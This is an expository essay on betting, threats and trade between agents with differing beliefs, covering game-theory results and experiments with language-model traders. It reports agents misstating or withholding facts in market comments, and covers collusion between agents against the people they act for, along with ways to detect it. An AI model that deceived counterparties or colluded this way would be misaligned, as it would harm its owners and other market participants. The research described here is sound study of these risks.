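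Kelly betting makes sense for an individual whose utility is the logarithm of whatever it stakes. Utility is rarely logarithmic in coalition weight, and it can jump when the weight crosses a threshold. Suppose A and B own the cake-dividing robot, start with equal weights, and forecast rain each day with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. After one rainy day A's weight is 0.6, and the robot still splits the cake. After a second it is 0.69, which is above two thirds, so A gets the whole cake. A party that cared only about its own share would ignore small bets that didn't affect that share, and would fight hard over bets near a threshold. Yet under the joint plan, the weights follow the same simple formula throughout.

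A party may even lose by its own estimate. Suppose A starts with a weight of 0.7, and the forecasts of rain are again 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With fixed weights, A would always get the whole cake, for a utility of 30. Under the joint plan, A's weight becomes 0.90 after rain and 0.37 after a dry day, so A gets the whole cake if it rains and half if it doesn't. By its own beliefs, A now expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28, while B expects 0.8 × 20 = 16 instead of nothing. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B's gain of 16 justifies A's loss of 2, but A would refuse the plan if B's gain did not count.

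Demski therefore calls these bets altruistic, concluding that agents who somehow settle on a Pareto-optimal policy together bet for the common good. Demski also warns against applying the result to money. Coalition weights are more like exchange rates than money, because nobody spends them. If A and B valued money by its square root instead of its logarithm, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give A $94 of the $100, not $80. An altruistic agent therefore has no general reason to bet its money by the Kelly formula.

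### Whether both parties really gain

All of this assumes that a plan is better when each party prefers it given its own beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) object in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that these shared preferences mean little when they depend on beliefs that cannot all be right.

The paper compares two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so they swap and Alice ends up with both apples. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is two thirds, and Bill thinks it is one third, so they bet their dollars on it. The same equations describe both trades. Alice values an apple twice as much as a banana, Ann values a dollar if oil is above $100 twice as much as a dollar if it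 isn't, and Bob and Bill have the reverse preferences. The difference is that Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while Alice and Bob can't be mistaken about which fruit they like. An observer who wanted to help would therefore have some reason to talk to Ann and Bill, but no reason to talk Alice out of the swap.

Gilboa and colleagues would allow some trades between people who disagree. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose its initial $1 million investment if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, puts it at 0.3 but still offers the $1 million in return for half of any profit. He would gain on average at any probability above one sixth, so they could make the same deal if they both believed 0.9 or both believed 0.3.

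Under their test, a trade is a no-betting-Pareto improvement if everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. Nobody has to hold this belief. The start-up passes, and so does the insurance between the two companies with opposite exposure to a late delivery, because both companies would gain if the chance of lateness were one half.

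The rain plan fails because, if A and B both put the chance of rain at *q*, A expects 20 + 60*q* dollars and B expects 80 − 60*q*. These add up to $100, so they cannot both exceed the $50 that an equal split guarantees. Risk aversion makes the plan even less attractive. At an even chance of rain, which is the average of the two forecasts, each party would value the plan as much as a certain $40, compared with $61 by its own forecast.

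A more drastic example comes from earlier work by Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler, which Gilboa and colleagues retell in a 2012 version of their paper. Two gentlemen are about to fight a duel to the death. Each is 90% sure of winning and would leave town if he thought his chance of dying was above 20%, so both prefer to fight. If they shared the same belief about who would win, at least one of them would see at least a 50% chance of his own death, so no shared belief could make both willing to fight.

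If a bet fails the test, the test leaves betting and not betting unranked. A rival criterion by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong goes further and can rank not betting above betting. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) also proposes a criterion under which restricting trade can be desirable when beliefs differ.

The test has a loophole, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a sponsor adds a clause to the rain plan that pays both parties a million dollars if it snows in July, which both consider impossible. The plan then passes, because both would prefer it if they shared a belief that snow is likely. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test that would close the loophole by requiring everyone to prefer the trade under each party's actual belief. The start-up still passes,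 since Barry expects to gain under either party's belief, 0.3 or 0.9, and Agnes risks no money.

### What each view advises a designer

Critch thinks the designer of a shared system should include the parties' bets in the plan. The parties are more likely to accept a plan worth $61 to each of them than one worth $50. Critch and Russell think this could matter a great deal if two countries are deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build separate ones. They add that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. After 30 days, B has almost no influence left and a strong reason to leave, so the designer has to make leaving difficult or keep the losses small.

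Honest forecasts are another requirement, and Critch lists them among the unsolved problems. In the rain example, B does better by shading its forecast towards A's. If A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.4 instead of 0.2, B gets $33 after rain and $75 after a dry day. By B's real beliefs, this is worth a certain $64, up from $61 with an honest forecast, while the plan's value to A falls to $55. B gives up $5 after a dry day, which it considers likely, for $13 after rain, and these are better terms than an honest forecast would give it.

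Gilboa and colleagues would have the designer ask, before anyone signs a contract, for a single belief that would justify it for every party. They imagine a regulator requiring this of large financial deals. The regulator would need to know the payments and the parties' attitudes to risk, but not their actual beliefs, and the calculation is easy. Software could run the same check on contracts between AI agents. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for such limits is strongest when an institution manages other people's money. A pension fund, for example, would struggle to defend poor returns by saying that it had adopted an optimistic belief on its members' behalf.

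Like the pension fund, most AI agents bet their owners' money on forecasts that the owners may never have seen. Critch's parties, by contrast, hold the conflicting beliefs themselves and know what the other side thinks when they choose the plan. We would therefore apply the shared-belief test to agents that bet for their owners without asking, but allow the bets when the owners know that they themselves disagree and still want to bet.

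A designer could also limit the size of the bets, though neither side proposes this. If each party must get at least $30 of the $100, the rain plan pays $70 and $30. Each party values that plan at $59 by its own forecast, so the limit costs each only about $1.50. Under a shared belief of one half, the limit raises the plan's value from $40 to $46. The limit removes the last part of the bet, which adds little to the gain the parties see but causes most of the harm an outsider sees.

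Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original test may be too narrow for agents that do not commit to a single set of probabilities. This could matter for language models, whose stated probabilities often depend on how they are asked.

### Threats between agents from different developers

Differing beliefs made both parties in the rain example expect to gain, but they can also lead to an outcome that both sides wanted to avoid. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay by Jesse Clifton, considers developers that separately release agents to act for them. Each agent has private information, such as its abilities and commitments. Standard game theory assumes that the agents have a common prior over this information, but separate developers have no reason to arrive at one by default. The essay calls this the prior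 selection problem.

In its main example, one agent, Threatener, demands resources from another, Target, and threatens serious damage if Target refuses. Threatener may have committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose Target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 from the damage. Target should give in if it thinks the probability that Threatener is committed is above 20/100, or 0.2. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects Target to give in, because carrying it out would hurt Threatener too. The outcome therefore depends on Target's probability and on what Threatener thinks that probability is.

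| Target's probability that Threatener is committed | What Threatener thinks it is | What a committed Threatener and Target do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threatener threatens, and Target gives in and loses 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Threatener makes no threat |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Threatener makes no threat, although Target would have given in |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Threatener threatens, Target refuses, and Target loses 100 |

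Only the last case ends in damage. Threatener has overestimated how seriously Target will take the threat, and the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 0.2. An error of the same size does no harm if both values are on the same side. The problem matters most for threats because a small misjudgement about the other side's beliefs can turn a loss of 20, or no loss, into a loss of 100.

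### Agreeing on priors in advance

Clifton discusses three remedies, which require different amounts of cooperation. The developers could build a single agent together, in which case Critch's theorem describes what it should do. They could keep separate agents but choose their designs jointly. Or they could agree only on a method for setting a common prior in the most dangerous encounters.

The method has to be hard to manipulate. If the agents averaged their reported probabilities, Target would understate its own. With honest reports of 0.3 from Threatener and 0.2 from Target, the average would be 0.25 and Target would have to give in. But Target could lower the average to 0.15 by reporting 0, and so avoid the threat. Clifton suggests that the developers instead agree on a formula that fits the probability to data both agents have seen. If 5 of the last 50 such threats came from agents that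 were really committed, both would use 0.1.

This works best for frequent disputes with a public record, such as threats to cancel a supply contract. Catastrophic threats are rare, so the formula would have little data to use. An agent that expected to make threats could also raise the figure by first carrying out a few that do it little harm.

Agreeing on a number does not remove the conflict of interest either. Target gives up the resources if the common figure is above 0.2 and keeps them if it is below, so bargaining over the prior is partly bargaining over the resources. Target also may not act on the agreed figure. Suppose the formula gives 0.3 but Target's own estimate is 0.1. Target then expects to lose 10 by refusing and 20 by giving in. It will refuse unless the developers have built the agents to follow the agreed figure, and if Threatener trusted the agreement, the threat goes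 ahead.

Threatener could avoid the damage without sharing Target's prior. It only needs to know what Target believes, or that Target will refuse. One commenter on the essay similarly argues that results should be fairly good if even one agent knows who it is dealing with, and that in a deterministic setting no agent would ever carry out a threat. Developers may therefore do better to publish how an agent responds to threats than to negotiate a prior, at least if others can verify the claim. Publishing would be especially useful for an agent that always refuses, since Threatener would then have nothing to gain.

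Another option is to design rules that do not need a common prior. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models AI agents that may hold different beliefs about each other's private information and future behaviour. A central mechanism can take confidential reports from the agents and send each of them private recommendations. It could warn Threatener, without revealing why, that Target will refuse, but both developers would first have to trust whoever runs it.

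## What language-model agents do when they are given a market

People trade in laboratory markets even when in theory they have little reason to. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran one such market 19 times with groups of about 18 people, and then ran it with language models. Each participant began with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back all the shares at 14 each.

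At these rates, a share is always worth 14. Its expected dividend is 0.7, the same as the interest on 14 units of cash. Trading cannot make the group richer, because a sale only changes who holds the share and who holds the cash. A sale at 20 therefore works much like a bet. A buyer who keeps the share to the end loses an average of 6 in today's money, and the seller gains an average of 6.

The average price in the human markets was 31, and the highest was 102. Even with lucky dividends, someone who bought at 31 would have earned less by holding the share than by keeping the cash, because the higher dividend was 1.0 and 31 units of cash earned 1.55 in interest. The only way to profit was to resell the share to someone who would pay more. This can be a rational plan for a person who thinks that others are confused, so the prices do not show that every buyer made a mistake. But the buyers cannot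 all have been right, since somebody had to hold each share when the experimenters paid 14 for it.

### Six models in the same market

Henning and colleagues next ran markets in which all 20 traders were instances of the same language model. They measured mispricing as the mean squared gap between the price and 14. Mispricing was 430 for the average human price and 26 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models, but below 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Henning and colleagues therefore describe the models' approach as "textbook-rational".

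The accuracy of a market's price does not show whether agents are trading speculatively. In the GPT-3.5 markets, prices kept rising although trading almost stopped towards the end. When no buyer offers as much as any seller asks, the software still reports a price, which is the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. Agents that share a mistaken view of the value can therefore push the price up without trading.

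The prompt also encouraged agents to look for trades. It included statements that other traders might not always make optimal decisions, and that an agent might have to accept the other side's price to get an order filled. The no-trade theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone else to be rational, so an agent that believes other traders may make poor decisions can have a good reason to trade.

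### Twenty copies that know the value

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a 20-period version of this market with 14 models. They told the agents in the prompt that a share was always worth exactly 14, but the mean squared gap in single-model markets still ranged from almost zero to 114. The table shows seven of the models. The typical gap is the square root of the mean squared gap, and the last column shows how much the agents' wealth differed within a period.

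| Model | Mean squared gap from 14 | Typical gap | Variance of wealth between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 0.5 | 20.6 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 10.3 | 278.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 | 31.2 |

The same model can produce very different figures in different experiments. GPT-4o had a mean squared gap of 0.8 in Henning and colleagues' markets and 27.6 here, although this prompt was more explicit about the value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 0.5 in their markets and 18.5 here.

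Trade between these agents is harder to explain than mispricing. All 20 have the same weights, holdings, knowledge of the dividends and goal, which is to end with as much cash as possible. They also have the same need for cash and face the same risks. If one of them has a good reason to buy at 16, so do the other 19, and nobody should sell. If they all made the same error, the price would be wrong, but they still wouldn't trade.

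The last column of the table suggests that the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 agents hardly traded, because each model's agents had equal wealth to within rounding. The agents start with identical portfolios, so their wealth can differ only if they trade. Even trades at exactly 14 would make a difference, because the buyer then receives a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 while the seller earns 0.7 in interest. The Qwen3 agents also kept the price close to 14, but they must have traded, because their wealth differed.

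Still, a lack of trade among copies is weak evidence that they reason well. Copies that all make the same offers will not trade with each other, whether they offer to buy at 13 and sell at 15 or to buy at 24 and sell at 26.

Ouyang and Sui also asked every agent to forecast prices, and found that agents traded more when their forecasts were further apart, as we would expect if agents trade because they disagree. But in the simplest version of the analysis, which also includes markets that mix two models, the spread of forecasts explains only about 3% of the variation in trading volume. Even when all forecasts agree, the fitted line predicts trades worth 61 units of cash per period, or about four shares at a price of 14.

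Random sampling can make copies' answers differ, and an early difference can last because each agent keeps private notes from one period to the next. The disposition effect, a habit known from human investors, may then make that difference matter more. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid. If one copy happened to buy at 13 and another at 16, the copy that paid 13 would be more inclined to sell at 15, although what it paid has no bearing on the share's value.

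The agents also tended to expect recent price rises to continue. This explains mispricing better than it explains trade, because all the copies see the same prices.

Some agents bought in order to resell. Ouyang and Sui had another model score the agents' notes for such plans from 0 to 1, and the scores were about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Tirole's argument against bubbles applies here. If all 20 copies intend to sell before the last period, they cannot all succeed, and each copy could have foreseen this from its own plan.

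Changing the prompt changed the price, even though it added no information about the share. The average price was about 17 with the standard prompt. It rose to 22 when the prompt encouraged agents to buy for resale and fell to about 15 when the prompt discouraged it.

The set-up may also have contributed to the trading. The order form in the prompt allowed "BUY" or "SELL" with a quantity above zero and listed no option to do nothing. Agents could also earn up to 20 units of cash per period for accurate forecasts, compared with an expected 2.8 in dividends on their initial shares. An agent might therefore trade to bring the price closer to its own forecast.

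### Learning from what others trade

Nobody in that market had private evidence about the value of a share. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave agents different evidence to see whether they could infer each other's evidence from their trades. Three agents bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target, which depended on three facts about its sales, each equally likely to be true or false. The prompt explained these rules to every agent, so they had a common prior. The agents took turns in a subsidised market, where they could trade or hold.

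| Level | What each agent knows | The answer is "yes" if | Facts that are really true | Median probability of the right answer, January | Markets solved, best January teams | Markets solved, April models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All three | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Two | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All three | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
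| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All three | 0.5 | 22% | 17% |

The median probabilities come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models, in 12 teams of three. The "best" January teams are the four that ranked highest on a general index of model ability. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A market counts as solved if its final price is within 0.1 of the truth.

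At the hardest level, agents have to learn from a price that does not move. Each of the three agents knows two of three facts, and each is missing a different one. All three facts are true, so the answer is "no", but at first no agent knows this.

1. Agent 1 sees two true facts. The answer is "yes" if fact 1 is false and "no" if it is true, so agent 1 sets the price at 0.5. It would have set the price at zero if it had seen two false facts. Everyone can therefore infer that fact 2 or fact 3 is true.
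2. Agent 2 also sees two true facts and leaves the price at 0.5. If fact 3 had been false, agent 2 would have inferred that fact 2 was true, and it would have known the answer. Everyone can therefore infer that fact 3 is true.
3. Agent 3 already knew that facts 1 and 2 were true. It now knows all three, and should move the price to zero.

An agent needs the same kind of reasoning to turn down the bet in the port-report example.

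The April models did better than the best January teams at every level except the hardest. Among the "very hard" markets, the share that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30% in January to 10% in April, but the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. An agent that ignored everyone else's trades would also choose 0.5, since the two facts it knows leave the answer at even odds. So the newer models made fewer bold mistakes, but there is no sign that they drew the necessary inference from other agents' trades more often.

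The results at the "hard" level may overstate how well the weakest models make inferences. Their prices drifted to about 0.75 at both the "hard" and "very hard" levels, although the correct price was 1 at the "hard" level and 0 at the "very hard" level. Because the same facts were true in every market at a given level, a general bias towards "yes" can look like successful inference.

People find this kind of reasoning hard too. The "very hard" level is a version of a well-known puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat but their own. Galanis notes that people in laboratory versions follow the theory well in the simplest case but much less well as the number of steps grows. Galanis also cites economist Terri Kneeland's estimate that 93% of participants in another experiment were rational, but only 44% were also confident that others were rational and that others believed the same of them.

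Because the market is subsidised, the experiment tests whether agents learn from prices, not whether they refuse bets. Even so, many agents would have done better to hold. If they had all reasoned perfectly and traded in turn, they would have gained £25 each on average. But in the January markets they lost £46 each on average, and only one of the eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, made a profit.

A single confident mistake can outweigh several successes. If a market opens at 50%, the three agents gain about £69 between them when it ends at the right answer, but lose about £391 when it ends at 99% on the wrong one.

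In half of the market designs, agents could also post public comments. Honest comments would have revealed the answer at once, but allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. Agents were more likely to withhold or misstate their facts at the three harder levels than at the easy one. An agent that wants to profit from its information has a reason to do this until its own last trade, after which honesty can't reduce its profit. But the agents that traded first and second in each cycle became little or no more open after their last trades, which suggests that they were not planning around their own remaining trades.

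### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of a model may rarely bet against each other even when they fail to learn from each other's trades, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten instances of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, trade on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between two instances' errors was 0.70.

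If *N* agents have errors with a correlation of ρ, their combined forecasting power is roughly that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, this is about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single instance, and a market of 40 did no better.

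Mixing models made the agents' errors somewhat less correlated. Across four model families of similar size, the error correlation was 0.68 between instances of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents provide about as much information as 2.2 independent forecasters.

These correlations also indicate how often two agents would want to take opposite sides of a bet. On a question with two answers, two agents disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of *e*, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ). The table applies this formula to agents that are wrong 30% of the time.

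| Error correlation | How often two agents disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 42% |
| 0.40 (different models) | 25% |
| 0.70 (copies) | 13% |

By this estimate, two different models would disagree about twice as often as two copies. But disagreement can increase without any agent gaining information. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls how randomly Llama chooses its words from 0.3 to 1.0, the error correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy stayed about the same. At a 30% error rate, two copies would then disagree on 19% of questions instead of 6%, giving them three times as many chances to bet with each other.

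Part of the error correlation comes from preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that were rated higher. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Training models this way may therefore make copies less likely to bet with each other, but also less useful as a group of forecasters.

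The questions in this experiment were about common misconceptions, which models trained on similar text may share more often than errors about, say, late deliveries. The experimenters also had each agent buy shares whenever its stated confidence in an answer exceeded the market price, so it could not decide that the price reflected something it had overlooked.

### The winner's curse

An auction can call for the same kind of inference as a bet. Suppose an item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The highest bidder has then probably overestimated it. Bidders who do not allow for this tend to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

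*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with human bidders from published experiments. In sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, the bids of GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, differed from the theoretical benchmark by no more than about 1%. Its bids were much further from the benchmark when bidders had only noisy estimates of a common value.

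| Bidders | Winner pays its own bid | Winner pays the second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 15% |
| The other four models | 54–60% | 27–41% |

The numbers in the experiment make it less clear that GPT-5-mini reasons well about its own value but badly about what other bidders know. The true value was between 20 and 29, and each bidder's signal could be off by up to 20 in either direction. For a bidder that knows these ranges, a signal of 35 is equally likely whatever the true value is, so the bidder should ignore the signal and estimate the value at 24.5, the middle of the range.

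If the highest signal wins, winning with a signal of 35 means both rivals had lower ones. By our calculation, this should reduce the estimate only to about 24.1. A bidder that takes its signal at face value overestimates the value by more than 10. Most of the possible overpayment comes from trusting one's own signal too much, and little from failing to learn from winning. The figures for GPT-5-mini also come from only 30 bids in each format, so Shah and colleagues provide at most weak evidence about how well models infer what others know.

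### Whether the agents could refuse

None of these experiments directly tests the no-trade theorem. A direct test would give agents a common prior, different evidence and a zero-sum bet they could refuse. In these experiments, agents either had no simple way to refuse or had some other reason to trade.

| Experiment | Could an agent decline? | Other reasons to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | Yes, the prompt said that orders were optional | A warning that other traders might make mistakes, and a reward for accurate forecasts |
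| Ouyang and Sui | The order form listed no such option | A reward for accurate forecasts |
| Galanis | Yes, by holding | The operator's subsidy |
| Begin and colleagues | No, a fixed rule decided when it bet | The operator's subsidy |
| Shah and colleagues | Only by bidding too low to win | A possible gain at the seller's expense |

Most of the prompts also told agents to maximise their earnings. This gives a rational agent no reason to trade when nobody has an advantage, but a model may take it as a request to be active. An experimenter could test this by telling some agents that doing nothing is a good decision. If those agents trade much less than the others, the original wording caused some of the trading.

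The models' age is another limitation. Most date from 2024 or 2025, and even the newest, from the spring of 2026, are no longer among the strongest. In Galanis's experiment, all failures at the "medium" level disappeared within a few months as models improved. We would therefore not use the price bubbles of GPT-4o Mini to predict what current models would do. The lack of progress at the "very hard" level is a better reason for caution, but that test also needs to be rerun with current models.

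With a few changes, Ouyang and Sui's market could usefully test why copies trade with one another. The experimenter could add an explicit option to do nothing, drop the reward for forecasts and charge both sides a small fee per share. Some of the markets would also show every agent the average of all 20 forecasts before it places an order. If random differences between the copies cause the trading, most of it should stop in those markets, because no copy has a reason to trust its own forecast over the average. If the copies keep trading there despite the fee, random differences cannot fully explain it. The experimenter could then erase each agent's notes and trading history between periods to see whether the copies trade because they remember different things.

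## Trade as evidence of collusion between agents

In some markets where every agent was a copy of the same model, the copies kept trading with each other although none had a good reason to. Someone who saw only the trades might suspect collusion, which is coordination between agents against the interests or rules of those they act for or deal with. They might suspect the same of two sellers' agents that never undercut each other. But mistakes, habits and chance can also lead to unexplained trade or a lack of competition.

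### Trades with no visible reason

Suppose agents A and B work for different companies and trade contracts on late deliveries. Others sell the contract at 50 cents, but A keeps buying it from B at 60. After 1,000 contracts, A's company has paid B's company $100 more than it needed to. This could be a side payment, such as A's reward to B for staying out of an auction that A wanted to win.

If A and B instead pass the same contract back and forth at 50 cents, neither gains money or ends up with a position, but the market records a lot of trading. This is a wash trade, which only simulates activity, whether made with oneself or a partner. Traders use wash trades to make a market look busy or to collect rewards for volume, and US law prohibits them.

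Repeated trades can also have innocent explanations:

| Innocent explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agents are hedging or have different priors | Each takes the best price on offer and keeps a position that fits its owner's business or its own forecast |
| One agent is a market maker, which always offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between its two prices | It trades with anyone who accepts its prices |
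| Copies give different answers by chance | Fresh copies with no shared history trade just as often, and which of them buys is random |
| The instructions push agents to trade | Trading falls when the experimenter adds an option to do nothing |

Collusion becomes more likely if the two accounts have the same owner, or if one agent regularly passes up better prices to trade with the other.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched for wash trades on Polymarket, a prediction market whose users trade through anonymous crypto wallets. Wash traders repeatedly close the positions they open, but so do market makers. The difference is that wash traders deal mostly with each other. The method therefore scores each wallet in three steps:

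1. Start with how consistently the wallet closes its positions, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Replace this score with a weighted average of the wallet's starting score and the scores of the wallets it trades with.
3. Repeat until the scores settle, and classify trades between high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades.

Suppose the two parts of the average have equal weight. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and stay there. A market maker also starts at 1, but if its customers start at 0.2 and trade only with the market maker, its score settles at 0.73 and theirs at 0.47.

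The method flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume between November 2022 and October 2025, and 14% of its 1.26 million wallets. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% by early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of volume in sports markets but 3% in crypto markets. Wash trading was cheap because Polymarket charged no fees and did not check identities. It was also potentially profitable, because users hoped Polymarket would reward past trading with a new cryptocurrency.

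Fortune (2024) reported an earlier analysis by the crypto research firm Chaos Labs, which filtered out likely market makers and attributed about a third of the volume in the presidential election market to wash trading. Nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check such figures against, and Fortune (2025) noted that the later study also presents its figures as estimates. But Sirolly and colleagues found groups of wallets, some with tens of thousands of members, that traded almost entirely among themselves and also had links independent of the trades, such as direct transfers or common display names.

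This method could wrongly flag AI agents in an experiment. Twenty copies in a single-model market can trade only with each other, so they form a closed group by design. If they also close their positions often, they will look like wash traders. An investigator would need to know who owns each account and which model runs it.

### Agents that do not compete

Suppose agents A and B sell competing parts that cost $1 each to make. Competition would bring the price to about $1.47, but both agents charge $2. They may have an understanding that if either cuts its price, the other will start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never discuss it. But each agent may instead charge twice its cost out of habit.

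Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that prices alone cannot show whether agents are colluding. A cartel is a group of competitors that restrain competition to share a monopolist's profits, and it lasts only if the others punish a member that cheats. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's next price in the two versions. If both agents were charging $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the cut in full. Some response is normal, because a seller that only maximises its current profit would match 29 to 44% of a cut. To be evidence of a cartel, the response must be stronger than that and must make the cut unprofitable.

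Other tests check whether something other than collusion explains high prices. One multiplies every amount of money by ten, which should not change how competitive the sellers are. One small model learned to add 0.5 to a cost of 1, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It still added 0.5 when the cost was 10 and the competitive markup was 4.7, so it was following a fixed rule. Another test uses an agent that considers only the current period. Future punishment cannot deter this agent from cutting its price, so if it also keeps its price high, the threat of punishment is not the reason.

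High prices can also be mistakes. Before training, the same small model set prices far above the monopoly level and earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

Agents with different forecasts may also fail to bet with each other because of fees, because each has learned from the other's offer, or because they secretly share a goal. An experimenter could offer A the same bet with B and with an equally well-informed stranger. If A accepts only the bet with the stranger, it has some reason to spare B a loss.

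### How much a suspicious pattern should count

Suppose 1% of the pairs of agents in a market collude, and a suspicious pattern appears in 60% of colluding pairs and 3% of innocent ones. Among 10,000 pairs, 60 of the 100 colluding pairs show the pattern, and so do 297 of the 9,900 innocent pairs. A pair that shows the pattern therefore has a 60/357 chance of colluding, or about 17%.

Now suppose the agents are copies of one model, and sampling noise produces the pattern in 30% of innocent pairs. Colluding pairs behave as before, but 2,970 innocent pairs now show the pattern, so the chance that a pair showing it is colluding falls to 60/3,030, or about 2%. An investigator therefore needs to measure how often the pattern appears with the same models, prompts and market when the agents have no opportunity to coordinate.

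A small sample of innocent runs is not enough to estimate the chance of collusion precisely. If 3 of 100 innocent runs show the pattern, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the chance of collusion between 7% and 49%. With 30 of 1,000 runs, the chance of collusion is between 12% and 23%.

Seeing the pattern again in the same pair may add little evidence of collusion, because an innocent pair that shows it out of a fixed habit will show it every time. If the two sightings were independent, the second would raise the chance of collusion from 17% to 80%.

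On an exchange that rewards volume, charges no fees and does not check identities, 10% might be more realistic than the initial 1%. The chance of collusion would then be 69% with a baseline of 3%, or 18% with a baseline of 30%.

### Trading algorithms that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two speculators that can observe an asset's true value. Each can profit by buying when the price is too low, but large orders push the price up and reduce the profit for both. If both place smaller orders, they earn more in total. The speculators were Q-learning algorithms, which estimate by trial and error how profitable each action is in each situation. They could not communicate, and saw only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per market setting,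 continuing each one until neither strategy had changed for a million periods.

In a market with little random trading by others, the algorithms' profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which was about 75% of the way to a perfect cartel's profits. The algorithms had learned to punish each other without any agreement. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for one period, both traded aggressively in the next, and both were worse off. The extra profit disappeared when the experimenters hid the previous price.

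When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms also held back, but when one was forced to deviate, the others did not respond. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias that they call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order earns $10 on average but can lose $90 or gain $110 depending on luck, while a small order always earns $8. After a big loss, an algorithm may abandon large orders and never discover that it was unlucky, whereas after a big gain it keeps placing them and learns their true average. Bad luck therefore affects the algorithms for longer than good luck, and they come to prefer small orders.

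Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves rule out. The objection is most convincing for the noisy markets, where neither algorithm reacts to the other. Dou and colleagues accept that this case may not count as collusion as earlier work on pricing algorithms uses the term. Other traders lose money whether the cause is algorithms punishing each other or a learning bias, but the remedies differ. Hiding past prices can stop the punishment, whereas correcting the bias requires a better learning method.

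Tran and Yu later found the same bias in a similar market. Their Q-learning traders cut back their trading 86% as much as a cartel would, but the others never reacted when one deviated, and deviating was profitable. Traders that maximized only current-period profit cut back even more. The bias disappeared when the algorithms could also learn from what other orders would have earned.

### Language models that set prices

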